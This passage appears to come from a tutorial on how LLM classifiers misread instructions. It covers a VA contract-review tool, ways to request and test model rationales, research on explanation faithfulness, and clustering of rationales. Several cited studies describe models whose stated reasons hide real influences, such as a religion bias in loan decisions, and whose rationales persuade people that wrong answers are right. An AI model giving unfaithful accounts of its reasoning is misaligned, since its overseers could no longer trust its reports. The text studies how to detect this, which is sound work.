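Other errors at the VA came mainly from missing text rather than the meaning of the instruction. The program gave the model only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, or a few pages. According to ProPublica, OpenAI models could already accept more than 50 times as much, but Lavingia said he had to use an older one that the department had under contract. The prompt also told the model to flag contracts related to DEI, again without a definition, but the model flagged very few for that reason. The experts thought details about DEI were unlikely to appear in the opening pages.

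One contract paid for maintaining the ceiling lifts that staff use to move patients. The contract described the lifts as critical safety devices, but the model had recorded "not found" for every detail it was supposed to extract. It flagged the contract anyway, citing a lack of evidence of direct clinical support and an assumption that the work was administrative. Lacking information is not itself a mismatch, but the model treated the missing information as a reason to cancel, which Lavingia is unlikely to have wanted. An "unclear" label would have kept the model from flagging the contract on that basis.

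The most obvious errors were in the contract values. The tool valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, or roughly $37 billion in total. ProPublica found that some were worth as little as $35,000. It described the figures as hallucinations, but also traced some wrong values to outdated versions of contracts and others to irrelevant numbers on the page. Copying a number from the wrong place is an extraction error rather than a hallucination, because the number does appear in the record.

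The model gave the same figure for 1,100 different contracts. No plausible reading of "total contract value" would produce that result, so the error was not a mismatch. Clearer wording might have helped where a contract listed several amounts, but Lavingia could have taken the correct values from a public spending database without using a model.

### Telling the causes apart

Some mismatches produced more plausible outputs than other kinds of error did. The label on an internet contract looked reasonable beside its justification, whereas anyone who counted repeated values would have noticed the $34 million figures.

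| Output | Main cause | Mismatch? | Visible trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston Pops tapes labelled DEI | Undefined term, widened by "at all" | Yes, by Fox's stated rule | A reason that names no group |
| Colfax documentary labelled DEI | A broad rule that the user shared | No | A reason that names a race |
| Internet service flagged | No exception for essential support | Yes | The same phrase in nearly every justification |
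| Ceiling lifts flagged | Missing information, and no rule for handling it | In part | "Not found" in every field beside a firm label |
| About 1,100 contracts at $34 million | Extraction errors | No | One value repeated across unrelated contracts |

The remedies differ too. A definition of DEI could have corrected the label on the Boston Pops tapes, but if that definition had been Fox's own rule, the Colfax label would have stayed the same. Showing the model the whole contract could have helped with the ceiling lifts but not with internet service, because even a complete internet contract would not describe direct patient care.

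These diagnoses rest on individual examples. Neither the court nor ProPublica checked the model's labels against a random sample labelled by people who knew the intended rule, so neither case gives an error rate. ProPublica's experts were judging older models. A newer one might extract values far more accurately, but it would still have to infer what Lavingia meant by "core".

### The people who read the lists

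Lavingia answered the criticism mainly by saying that other people would vet his list. He told ProPublica that the department had cancelled no contract "without human review" and that its staff had later corrected the wrong values. "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says," he added. The VA said that its contracting experts and senior staff reviewed contracts several times before any cancellation.

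ProPublica identified at least two dozen contracts on the list that the department had since cancelled, including one for maintaining a gene sequencing device used in cancer research. This does not show that the tool caused the cancellations, because the VA had ended nearly 600 contracts in all and did not explain how it chose them. It is also unclear how much time the reviewers had. Before Lavingia arrived, staff sometimes had only a few hours to defend a contract, in at most 255 characters.

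Michael McDonald, the acting chairman of the NEH, noticed errors in Fox's spreadsheet by reading its "DEI Rationale" column, which he did not know ChatGPT had produced. On 1 April 2025 he wrote to Fox that projects should keep their funding where the rationale made clear that they had no DEI component. He later testified that the rationale for a project to digitise old books with movable flaps "mischaracterizes the grant". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation, so the errors he had noticed stayed in the list.

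## Asking the model for its reasons

Michael McDonald could question ChatGPT's labels on the humanities grants because the spreadsheet gave a reason for each one. The shop manager's filter returns only "yes" or "no". If she also asks for a reason, the model may write "price" beside a message it flagged because of a delivery fee, and she can notice the problem without working it out from the label.

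### What to request

If the manager asks the model to "explain your answer", it may do little more than reword the instruction. She learns more by asking for specific fields that she can check separately.

| Field | Request to the model | What the manager can check |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding words | Copy the shortest passage that settles the label, or write "none" | Whether the passage appears in the message |
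| Rule applied | State, in at most 20 words, a general rule that would settle similar messages | Whether this is the rule she meant |
| Label | "Yes" or "no" | Whether the label follows from the rule |

Software can do the first check by searching the message for the quoted words. This catches invented quotations, but a real quotation doesn't explain why the passage mattered. The rule does, and because it also applies to other messages, the manager can object to it before she has seen them.

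Listing the label's criteria in the prompt may also help. In *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (2025), models given such criteria went through them point by point, and their rationales became more complete and faithful. Rationales may also be easier to read when they are split into separate parts. In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) had models solve mathematical problems in short, self-contained steps with tags such as "fact" and "premise". Users rated this format more useful and easier to use than ordinary step-by-step reasoning, and the models solved the problems about as well with either format.

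The manager also needs rationales for the "no" labels. Her filter missed 40 complaints about late or missing parcels, and rationales for the flagged messages wouldn't explain why.

### Two rationales for the same message

The filter has flagged "£6 to deliver one pair of socks is a joke", which the manager did not want. This rationale exposes the applied reading:

> Deciding words: "£6 to deliver". Rule applied: any complaint about the delivery service counts, including its price.

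This one conceals it:

> The customer is clearly unhappy with the delivery of their order.

The second rationale is true and supports the label, but it would fit a message about a parcel that arrived a week late just as well. The manager can check whether a rationale would also suit a message she does want. If it would, it does not help her tell the two readings apart.

### Before or after the label

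A language model generates each word based on the words before it, so a rationale can influence the label only if the model writes the rationale first. If the label comes first, the model may simply write a rationale that fits it.

Models can give reasons for almost any label. In *EVADE*, Zuo, Plank and Peng (2025) asked four older Llama and Qwen models to explain each of three possible labels for 500 sentence pairs, and to skip any label they could not reasonably justify. Three of the models explained all three labels for every pair, and the fourth explained 2.87 on average. Human annotators explained an average of 1.76 labels per pair, but they explained only labels they had chosen themselves.

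When a label is plainly wrong, the model's rationale for it may be visibly flawed. *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* includes one that is repetitive, confused and mistaken about the text. A mismatch is harder to detect from the rationale, because the label is correct under a sensible reading of the instructions and the model can easily justify it.

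The order of the label and the evidence seems to have a modest effect on accuracy. *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (2025) compared both orders on five datasets. GPT-4's accuracy differed significantly on three, and was usually higher with the label first, while Gemini 1.5's did not differ significantly on any. Requiring supporting evidence raised accuracy by 3 to 8 percentage points on two datasets and made little difference on the other three. Both models are old, and many newer ones reason before they write any visible field, so the order probably affects them less.

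Reasoning before giving a verdict can also strengthen a model's bias. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), models compared two summaries written by the same language model, but one was falsely labelled as the work of an older kind of system. The labels shifted 45% of verdicts from Mistral, an open model, in the direction they favoured. When the prompt required structured reasoning, they shifted 71%.

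Asking a model for a reason can change its answer. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) found that asking for a one-sentence explanation changed how most of the tested models chose between risky options, and that asking for a longer mathematical explanation had a different effect. If the manager adds a rationale field and reruns the filter, she may therefore get a slightly different set of 1,200 messages.

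To investigate the table she already has, she can send each message back with its existing label and ask for the reason. This keeps the labels fixed, but the model writes every rationale after the fact. For a new pipeline that will always include rationales, it's better to have the model state its rule before the label, so that the rule might guide the label. She should try both orders on a few hundred messages and compare the labels.

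### The added cost

A yes-or-no filter outputs about 10,000 words for 10,000 messages. A 25-word rationale for each message adds 250,000 words. In a study of self-explanations discussed below, the explanations averaged 135 words and the models' full reasoning averaged 722. At those lengths, explanations for 10,000 messages would add about 1.4 million words, and full reasoning would add about 7.2 million.

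The choice of model can affect cost more than the length of the rationale does. In a study of verdicts with written reasons, each verdict cost $0.0030 with Gemini 3 Pro at low reasoning effort and $0.0556 with GPT-5.2 at its highest, which comes to $30 and $556 for 10,000 verdicts.

The manager's time may be the bigger constraint. At ten seconds each, 10,000 rationales would take her almost 28 hours to read. She can instead request rationales for a random sample of flagged and unflagged messages, or group similar rationales and read a few from each group.

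### When the rationale contains the right reading but the label doesn't follow it

A model's rationale can include the user's intended reading even when its label is based on another one. Ekekezie (2026), in *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?*, studied this in pipelines where one model drafts a text, a second criticises it and a third revises it using the criticism.

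In one example, a patient's dose has gone from 15 mg to 20 mg. The draft recommends 25 mg and must name the "previous dose" to return to if the patient has side effects. The right answer is 20 mg, the dose before the new change. But the patient's details include a field labelled "Previous Dose: 15mg", so a model that matches the phrase to the field will choose 15 mg.

The draft and the criticism were fixed texts. The model being tested had to decide whether the criticism was correct and give a rationale. Six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, produced 12,600 verdicts on variations of ten such examples, and 2,383 were wrong. For each wrong verdict, another model recorded whether the rationale stated the correct reading of "previous" and whether that reading had decided the verdict.

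| Situation | Wrong verdicts | Rationale stated the correct reading | Correct reading decided the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft wrong, critic explained why | 178 | 100% | 1.1% |
| Draft wrong, critic did not explain the correct reading | 895 | 60.8% | 2.6% |
| Draft right, critic objected anyway | 1,310 | 33.6% | 0.7% |

In most of the 895 cases in the middle row, the model raised the correct reading unprompted and then set it aside, usually in favour of the labelled field. In a similar example about software versions, Gemini 3 Flash wrote that going back to the current version was "logically the correct action in a real-world deployment", but accepted the critic's mistaken objection because the draft's wording did not match the field labels.

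Searching the rationales for "late or missing" could therefore mislead the manager, because she might find "the parcel was not late or missing, but the customer is complaining about delivery" beside a "yes". The rule field should contain only the rule that decided the label, and any other interpretations should go in a separate field.

Ekekezie calculated both measures only for wrong verdicts, and a verdict based on the correct reading would normally have been right, so the 2.6% does not mean that stated reasons hardly ever decide a model's answers. Both measures also rely on the text of the rationale, so they cannot show what happened inside the model. In nine of the ten examples, the critic in the middle row reached the right conclusion through a muddled argument, and some models may have been rejecting the argument. Almost half of the wrong verdicts came from three weak combinations of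 model and reasoning setting.

### When another model checks the rationale

A team might give a second model the first model's rationales and ask it to check the labels. Zhang and Wu (2026), in *What Do Rationales Communicate?*, tested how a rationale affects such a checker. For each of 400 questions that require facts from several documents, they changed the rationale but kept the evidence and the proposed answer the same. A DeepSeek model then gave its own final answer and judged whether the proposed answer was supported.

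The researchers paraphrased some rationales without changing their meaning. In others, they swapped a key fact or made the reasoning point to a different answer. They compared the checker's judgements of the edited rationales with its judgements of the originals.

| Change to the rationale | Judgement changed when the prompt mentioned checking the rationale | Judgement changed when it did not |
|---|---|---|
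| Harmless paraphrase | 1–4% | 0–2.5% |
| False fact or conflicting conclusion | 34–55% | 10–22% |

The checker responded to the rationale's content, since rewording alone had little effect. Its final answers changed less often, in 2% to 30% of cases with altered rationales. Removing the original rationales changed accuracy by at most one percentage point.

A single verdict of "supported" combined two judgements, one about the answer and one about the rationale. When Zhang and Wu asked about each separately on 100 of the questions, with altered rationales, the checker still accepted 84% to 90% of the answers but only 11% to 12% of the rationales. A checker for the delivery filter should likewise record in separate columns whether the label is right under the manager's rule and whether the rationale fits the message. Zhang and Wu's checker also missed some faults, and still accepted the output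 in 16 of the 42 valid alterations that were reviewed manually.

The researchers also audited 100 unaltered rationales, judging 66 consistent and 11 unfaithful. Most of the rest involved other problems, including 16 acceptable answers that automatic scoring had marked wrong and five wrong answers that the checker had correctly rejected.

In this audit, a rationale was "unfaithful" if it conflicted with the evidence or the answer. The sentence about a customer who is "clearly unhappy with the delivery" conflicts with neither, so it would pass. The 11% therefore doesn't estimate how often rationales hide the rule that produced a label. Eight of the 11 unfaithful rationales came from the dataset with the longest chains of reasoning, so short customer messages may cause fewer conflicts.

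### How faithful explanations are

Researchers often call an explanation *faithful* if it reflects what produced the answer. They usually cannot observe this directly, so they change the input and check whether the model behaves as its explanation implies.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for influences on models' decisions that the models leave out of their stated reasons. Their program creates pairs of job, loan or university applications that differ in one feature, and counts how often the decision changes. It then checks whether the model cited that feature as a reason. In one pair of loan applications, the only difference was a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one, citing the applicant's debts, and approved the other, saying good credit outweighed the same debts.

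Across 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. The researchers found other unmentioned influences across seven models. Their program was designed to find such cases and discarded features that the models usually cited, so the results show that explanations can omit a real influence but don't measure how often they do.

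Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked a different question: does an explanation help someone predict what the model will do next? They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In one task, a model decides whether a patient has heart disease and explains its answer. A second model, the predictor, then sees a similar patient who differs in at most two features, such as age, and guesses what the first model will answer. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it. The score is

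gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

A gain of 1 means that the explanations made every prediction correct, and 0 means they did not help. For GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.1%, a gain of about 0.096 / 0.275, or 35%, so the explanations removed about a third of the errors. Across the 18 models, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%.

Some explanations misled the predictors. For 5% to 15% of the pairs, depending on the model, all five predictors guessed wrong after reading the explanation. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue and kill four men instead of swerving and killing four women, citing a principle against taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve and kill the men.

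The average gain was only 6% on moral dilemmas, compared with 43% on predicting diabetes. These tasks used short lists of features, and a customer's message is less structured, so the figures may not apply to the delivery filter.

More capable models may not solve the problem. Mayne and colleagues found no clear improvement with size among the commercial models and little benefit from more reasoning. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), larger models succeeded more consistently at editing a text so that their own label for it would change. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites earlier work that found reasoning models substantially more faithful than other models but tested only one kind of misleading hint. These studies measure different things, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns against assuming that one measure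 applies to every kind of explanation, model and task.

A faithful explanation does not guarantee a correct answer. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found that less faithful answers tended to be more uncertain, but faithfulness was not consistently linked to correctness. For example, a model could accurately explain that it counts fees as delivery complaints, and the label would still be wrong for the manager.

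### Why an unfaithful rationale can still help

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that models' explanations are unlikely to come from introspection and may instead reflect "sycophancy", which the judge in the humanities case suspected in ChatGPT. But the manager only needs to know which reading the model applied, not how the model works internally. A rationale helps her find that reading if the rationale and the label tend to vary together.

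Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family (Claude 4.5 instead of GPT-5, for example) that had given the same answer. The second model had no access to the first one's workings, yet its explanations gave an average gain of 28% to 33%, compared with 30% to 36% for the models' own. Self-knowledge seems to add a little, but most of the gain comes from a sensible account of why someone might give that answer.

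Suppose 300 of the 1,200 flagged messages are complaints about fees. The rationale mentions price for 80% of these and for 5% of the other 900, which makes 240 + 45 = 285 messages. About 84% of those 285 are fee complaints, compared with 25% of all flagged messages. If the manager reads them, she will quickly see that the filter flags fee complaints, even though some rationales are wrong about what decided the label.

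This works only if the rationales are specific. If the model writes "unhappy with the delivery" for every message, the rationales cannot help her separate the different types of complaint.

### Testing a reason by changing what it cites

The manager can test a model's stated reason by changing the feature it refers to and running the message again. Suppose the filter flags "The £6 delivery fee is too high, and the box was soaked", and the model gives the fee as its reason. If she removes the fee complaint and the label stays "yes", the fee may have been irrelevant, or either complaint may have been enough. She can distinguish these possibilities by running the message with both complaints, with only the fee, with only the soaked box, and with neither.

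| Version of the message | If the fee decides | If either complaint is enough | If the box decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both complaints | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fee only | Yes | Yes | No |
| Box only | No | Yes | Yes |
| Neither complaint | No | No | No |

The rationale is right in the first case, incomplete in the second and wrong in the third. If the version with neither complaint still gets a "yes", something else in the message is affecting the label.

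A single label may change by chance. When Zhang and Wu repeated 400 checks with identical input, 1.5% of the support judgements changed. The manager should therefore test 20 or 30 messages and rerun the originals alongside the edited versions. If removing the fee made no difference, changes from "yes" to "no" and from "no" to "yes" would be equally likely. With six changes in the first direction and none in the other, the probability of a result this one-sided is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%. Arcuschin and colleagues used the same kind of test on a larger scale.

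An edit may change more than the cited feature. For example, removing the complaint about the fee also makes the message shorter and less angry. Arcuschin and colleagues used a model to discard edits with side effects, but some unlikely combinations remained. Mayne and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing existing records that differed in only one or two features. The manager could similarly look for real messages that complain only about a fee.

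She can also have the model propose the edits. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes tests in which a model removes the words it identifies as important, or rewrites the text so that its label should change, and researchers then run the model on the edited text. This saves work, but a failed test may only mean that the model's edit was poor.

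Another method edits the model's explanation instead of the record. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026), researchers changed a model's explanation to support a different label and gave it back to the model with the original question. If the answer changed to match, they counted the explanation as faithful. This is weaker evidence for the manager's purpose, because a model may follow any reason it receives, even one unrelated to its first answer.

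The manager can learn what affects the label by changing the record, whether or not the model's rationale was accurate. The rationale is still useful because it helps the manager choose which of a message's many features to test first.

### Whether rationales help people catch errors

A rationale can also persuade its reader that a wrong label is right. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave people problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry that most of them could not solve alone. Each person judged eight answers from an AI model, four of them wrong, as correct or incorrect. The study had five groups of 25 people.

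| Shown with the answer | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them. Their figures only partly support this, because the arguments raised acceptance of correct answers much more than of wrong ones. People shown arguments on both sides did best on wrong answers, but each group judged only about 100 of those. The seven-point difference from the group that saw no explanation is about one standard error, so it could easily be chance.

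Other experiments also found that explanations persuade people. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations made people rely more on the AI's predictions but did not clearly improve their decisions. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) collected 3,000 human ratings of answers to common-sense questions and found that arguments for or against an answer changed how plausible people considered it.

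But explanations sometimes help a great deal. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. People who saw only the AI's prediction got 48.5% right, while those who also saw its explanation got 72.5%, above the AI's 60%. Those who saw the explanation also recovered from more of the AI's errors, though still fewer than half.

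One likely reason for the difference is that LSAT questions contain the information needed to check an argument, whereas Palod and colleagues chose problems that people could not verify. The manager's position is closer to that of the LSAT group because she has the customer's message in front of her. Quoting the deciding words makes the check even easier.

The format of the reasons also matters, and people's preferences are a poor guide to which format works best. In *GRAPHIONALE*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) showed 204 people the same reasoning either as text or as a diagram of claims and objections. On verbal problems, people with the diagram followed wrong answers 14 percentage points less often but found it less satisfying and more effort to use. On visual puzzles, the diagram led to worse decisions, but people liked it more. The benefit on verbal problems appeared only for hard questions,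 so a diagram may help little with a short customer message.

All these experiments asked people to judge answers, but the manager has to judge a rule. She may accept a rationale that argues well for counting fees as delivery complaints, without noticing that her report is about late parcels. To guard against this, she can label a sample of messages herself before seeing the model's labels and rationales, then compare. She can also ask the model for the best reason to give the opposite label. For the message about socks, that reason might be that the customer does not mention a late or missing parcel, which would remind her of her own rule.

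## Clustering outputs and rationales

The shop manager would need more than three hours to read the rationales for her 1,200 flagged messages at ten seconds each. *Clustering* groups similar texts without a predefined list of categories. It might cut her reading time to a few minutes, because she can read a few examples from each group and decide whether that kind of message belongs in her report. The groups reflect the model's stated reasons, which may differ from what decided the labels.

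Suppose the rationales fall into four groups.

| Group | Flagged messages | Share | Does the manager want it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late or missing parcels | 760 | 63% | Yes |
| Damaged goods | 250 | 21% | No |
| Delivery fees | 130 | 11% | No |
| Courier conduct | 60 | 5% | No |

Three decisions cover all 440 unwanted messages. The manager may already have suspected a problem with fees, but damaged goods are almost twice as common.

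She should then add the three exclusions to her instruction and run the filter again. Deleting the three groups from the table would be quicker, but it could remove complaints she wants to keep, because a customer can complain about both a late parcel and a fee, and the rationale may mention only the fee.

### Preparing the texts

The "rule applied" field is the best part of a rationale to cluster, because it is short and general. If the pipeline produces text instead of a yes or no, the user can cluster the outputs directly. The analyst who asked for each patient's "discomfort level" and got physical symptoms would probably see groups with names such as "back pain" and "nausea", which would quickly expose the misreading.

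Rationales for "yes" and "no" labels should go into separate clustering runs. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Reliable and Explainable Offline Evaluation in Top-K Recommendation* (2026) clustered a model's reasons for "match" and "mismatch" verdicts separately because the two kinds differ so much.

The next step is to remove phrases that many rationales share, such as "the customer's message indicates that". Otherwise, two rationales may look similar only because they open the same way. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), a study of agreement between medical models, found that comparisons of whole rationales mostly reflect their shared topic, because the disagreement is almost entirely in the final sentences. The study therefore compared only the concluding claims, which it extracted with a fixed rule because a model asked to summarise its own reasoning might hide the incoherence being measured.

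Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, did use a model at this step. Their tool, which helps people find misbehaviour by AI agents, first summarises each action briefly, leaving out project-specific details. On one of their three datasets, a reviewer without these summaries would have had to look at about ten times as many actions to reach the first confirmed problem. The effect was smaller on the other two.

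For the delivery filter, a summary would leave out words such as "socks" and "lamp", which might otherwise cause the messages to be grouped by product. But it could also turn "£6 is too much for delivery" into "unhappy with the delivery", which fits all four groups. The manager should compare a few summaries with the original rationales before she clusters them.

### Grouping by density

The program then converts each rationale into a list of numbers, or *vector*, with an embedding model (another name for a sentence encoder). Zhong and colleagues' default model produces 3,072 numbers for each text. With so many dimensions, the distances between texts tend to be similar, which makes dense regions hard to find. Pipelines therefore often compress the vectors to a few dimensions with a method such as UMAP or t-SNE. Both methods are designed to keep close neighbours close, but the distances between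 far-apart groups on the resulting map mean little.

HDBSCAN, a common clustering method, then looks for regions where the points are dense. It first finds each point's *core distance*, which is the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour. The user sets k, which most software calls `min_samples`. The method then replaces the ordinary distance d between two points a and b with

d*(a, b) = max{core(a), core(b), d(a, b)}

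This moves isolated points further from everything else. HDBSCAN joins points, closest first, until all are connected, which produces a tree of small groups inside larger ones. It keeps a branch as a separate group only if the branch contains at least `min_cluster_size` points. It labels points that end up in no group as "noise".

The older method *k-means* requires the user to choose the number of groups and puts every text into one of them, however poorly it fits. HDBSCAN suits the manager better in this respect, because she does not know how many kinds of complaint the filter has flagged.

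Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues (2026), in *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?*, clustered 1,976 explanations that language models gave for their answers to psychological questionnaires. They removed stock phrases, embedded the explanations, compressed the vectors with UMAP and ran HDBSCAN with a minimum cluster size of 150 and `min_samples` of 30. This produced seven groups, which an expert with a background in psychology then read.

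### How the minimum size can hide a group

The minimum cluster size determines which parts of a misreading the manager can see. The table assumes that HDBSCAN separates her four groups cleanly.

| Minimum cluster size | Groups large enough to appear on their own | Unwanted messages without a group of their own |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | All four | 0 |
| 100 | Late or missing parcels, damaged goods, delivery fees | 60 |
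| 150 | Late or missing parcels, damaged goods | 190 |

With a minimum cluster size of 100, the 60 rationales about couriers would either be labeled as noise or be merged into a larger group. The manager would then exclude damaged goods and fees and run the filter again, but her count would still include the complaints about rude drivers. With a minimum above 250, none of the unwanted groups would be large enough to appear on its own.

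Fedorinina and colleagues used a minimum cluster size equal to 7.6% of their texts, which suited their aim of finding large, conservative clusters. The same share of 1,200 rationales is 91, which would also hide the courier group.

No single minimum cluster size works for every dataset. Zhong and colleagues tested HDBSCAN as an alternative to their own method and used the known answers to pick the best minimum, which was 128 on one dataset, 256 on another and 2 on the third. The manager has no known answers, so she could start with the smallest group that would matter to her report, perhaps 30 messages. She should also read some of the noise. If she clusters a random sample of 300 rationales to save money, the courier group will shrink to about 15, and she will need a lower minimum.

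Some tools set a minimum cluster size for unrelated reasons. Clio, Anthropic's system for studying how people use its Claude models, removes small clusters to protect privacy. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) gives the example of removing clusters with fewer than 50 chats. At that threshold, Clio would keep the courier group but remove a group of 40.

### Grouping with a language model

A language model can also do the grouping. The direct method puts all the rationales in one prompt and asks for groups. Chirkova, Ajayi and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge*, propose a *cumulative* method, which they used to sort explanations of errors in generated text:

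1. The first explanation starts a group, and the model writes a short name and description for it.
2. For each later explanation, the model reads the current list of groups and decides whether one of them fits.
3. If one fits, the program adds one to its count. If none fits, the model names and describes a new group.

Sorting 1,200 rationales into four groups this way takes 1,199 decisions and four names. The method never revises an earlier decision, so the order of the rationales can affect the groups. If the model names the first group "delivery problems", it may put every later complaint there. The manager can check for this by shuffling the rationales and running the method again.

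*How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (2026) adds a human check. A model matches each description to an existing category or proposes a new one, and the paper's six co-authors decide whether to accept its suggestion. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) applies Chirkova and colleagues' general approach with a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Before grouping the runs of an AI agent, it uses the model to describe each run in six ways, including the agent's main error and how the agent checked its work. *Insights Generator* (2026) gives its own AI agents 14 functions for studying large collections of agent logs, including one that extracts features from every log and one that summarises a group.

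Another approach names the groups before sorting anything into them. *LLM Comparator* (Kahng, Wexler and colleagues, 2024) describes a Google tool for developers who want to know why an automatic rater prefers one model's answers to another's. A language model shortens the rater's rationales into bullet points and proposes a varied set of group names from a sample of these points. The program then puts each bullet point into every group whose name is similar enough, measured by the cosine similarity of their vectors.

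A bullet point can therefore belong to several groups. This helps when a customer complains about both a late parcel and a rude driver, but the group counts may then add up to more than 1,200. Users can also add their own groups. If the manager already suspects that fees are a problem, she can type "charges too much for delivery" and see how many rationales match.

### Agreement with human groupings

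Chirkova and colleagues compared automatic groupings with human ones using the adjusted Rand index (ARI). The ordinary Rand index (RI) is the share of all pairs of items on which two groupings agree, either by putting the pair together or by keeping it apart. The adjusted version corrects for chance:

ARI = (RI − expected RI) / (1 − expected RI)

Identical groupings score 1, and random ones score about 0. The researchers used 297 real errors from 12 datasets. They also made larger synthetic sets by having GPT-4o rephrase known errors in many ways.

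| Method | Real errors | Synthetic errors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, cumulative | 0.14 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o, direct | 0.15 | 0.63 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, cumulative | 0.13 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, direct | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, cumulative | 0.11 | 0.50 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, direct | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| k-means | 0.05 | 0.44 |
| HDBSCAN | 0.01 | 0.13 |

The cumulative method clearly helped the small Qwen model. It also held up better with GPT-4o on large collections. The direct method's score with GPT-4o fell from 1 to 0.05 as the number of items rose from 100 to 1,000. But the direct method did better with Gemini on both kinds of data. Models from late 2026 may handle 1,200 short rationales in one prompt without trouble.

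Every method scores poorly on real errors, but only partly because of the clustering. The methods grouped GPT-4o's explanations of the errors, and those explanations matched the human diagnosis in only 66.3% of cases. Each dataset was also small, with 9 to 38 errors, and two people could reasonably group the same errors differently.

The small datasets may explain HDBSCAN's score of 0.01 on real errors, since a density method works poorly with so few points, but they do not explain its 0.13 on the larger synthetic sets. The researchers used embeddings from BERT, a much older model, so newer embeddings might do better. Until someone tests this, a manager who uses HDBSCAN has good reason to compare its groups with a language model's.

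*Clio* (2024) reports a much better result for a pipeline that embeds, clusters and then describes its texts. The pipeline recovered the known categories of 19,476 synthetic chats with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. That test was probably easier, because chats about different topics use different words, whereas rationales about fees and late parcels share a topic and much of their vocabulary.

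### Whether people learn from the groups

Kahng and colleagues watched six Google employees use LLM Comparator on their own recent evaluations. One had noticed that the baseline model explained its code while their own model gave only the code. A group called "Provide clear explanations" had a much higher count for the baseline, which supported this impression. Another had been searching for refusals with phrases such as "I'm sorry". They opened a group called "Avoids harmful content" and found several useful search terms, including some they had already looked for by hand.

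The second case is closer to what the manager needs, because the group led the participant to phrases they had not thought of. The sessions lasted about 45 minutes and had no comparison group, so they show how people used the tool but not whether it saved time.

*Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues, 2025) turns clusters of reasons into rules for what a model counts as harmful. Each reason lists what supports the verdict and what counts against it. The model labeled a question about cutting the heads off fish "harmful" because of the words about cutting off heads, despite the cooking context. A user who reads this can see which exception to add to the instruction.

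The rules gave the same verdict as the model for 57% to 98% of texts, depending on the dataset and the model. But they were not much help to the 18 people who tried to predict the model's verdicts using either these rules or rules from an older word-based method. Participants were right 60% of the time with these rules and 58% with the older method's, which was not a significant difference. Guessing between two answers would be right about half the time. The researchers acknowledge that participants struggled to understand the rules. The manager may find a group name with five real messages easier to use than a formal rule, although the study did not test this.

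The best evidence on reviewing effort comes from Zhong and colleagues. Their tool highlights behaviour that is more common in one group of runs than in others. A reviewer who followed its suggested order would have reached the first confirmed problem after checking 6 to 23 times fewer items than with random sampling. The researchers calculated this from the order of the items and did not time any reviewers. The tool works best with a second set of results for comparison, which the manager may not have.

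None of these studies timed people looking for a misread instruction with and without clusters, so the "few minutes" for the delivery example is a guess based on the amount of reading. It doesn't include the time to set up the pipeline.

### Steering the groups towards a question

A model can group the same messages by product, by the customer's tone or by what went wrong. *ClusterFusion* (2025) argues that clustering is underspecified until the user states a goal. A model can therefore misread the manager's request to "group these rationales" in the same way as her original filter instruction.

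*Controllable Clustering with LLM-driven Embeddings* (Pang-Naylor, Manivasagan et al., 2025) tested two ways of stating the clustering goal. One puts an instruction such as "Identify the sentiment" before each text when embedding it. The other has GPT-4.1-mini rewrite each text before embedding, either to keep only the relevant information or to remove a theme that dominates the clusters.

They used datasets in which every text has two independent labels. One contains 1,000 customer support messages labelled by topic and by sentiment, and another contains 414 programming questions labelled by programming language and by purpose, such as fixing a bug. They scored the groups with the V-measure, V = 2hc / (h + c), where h is high when the texts in each group share a label, and c is high when texts with the same label are in the same group.

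| Method | Support: topic | Support: sentiment | Programming: language | Programming: purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 0.81 | 0.00 | 0.83 | 0.02 |
| Instruction before the text | 0.04 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.04 |
| Keep only the relevant information | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.02 |
| Remove the dominant theme | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.29 |

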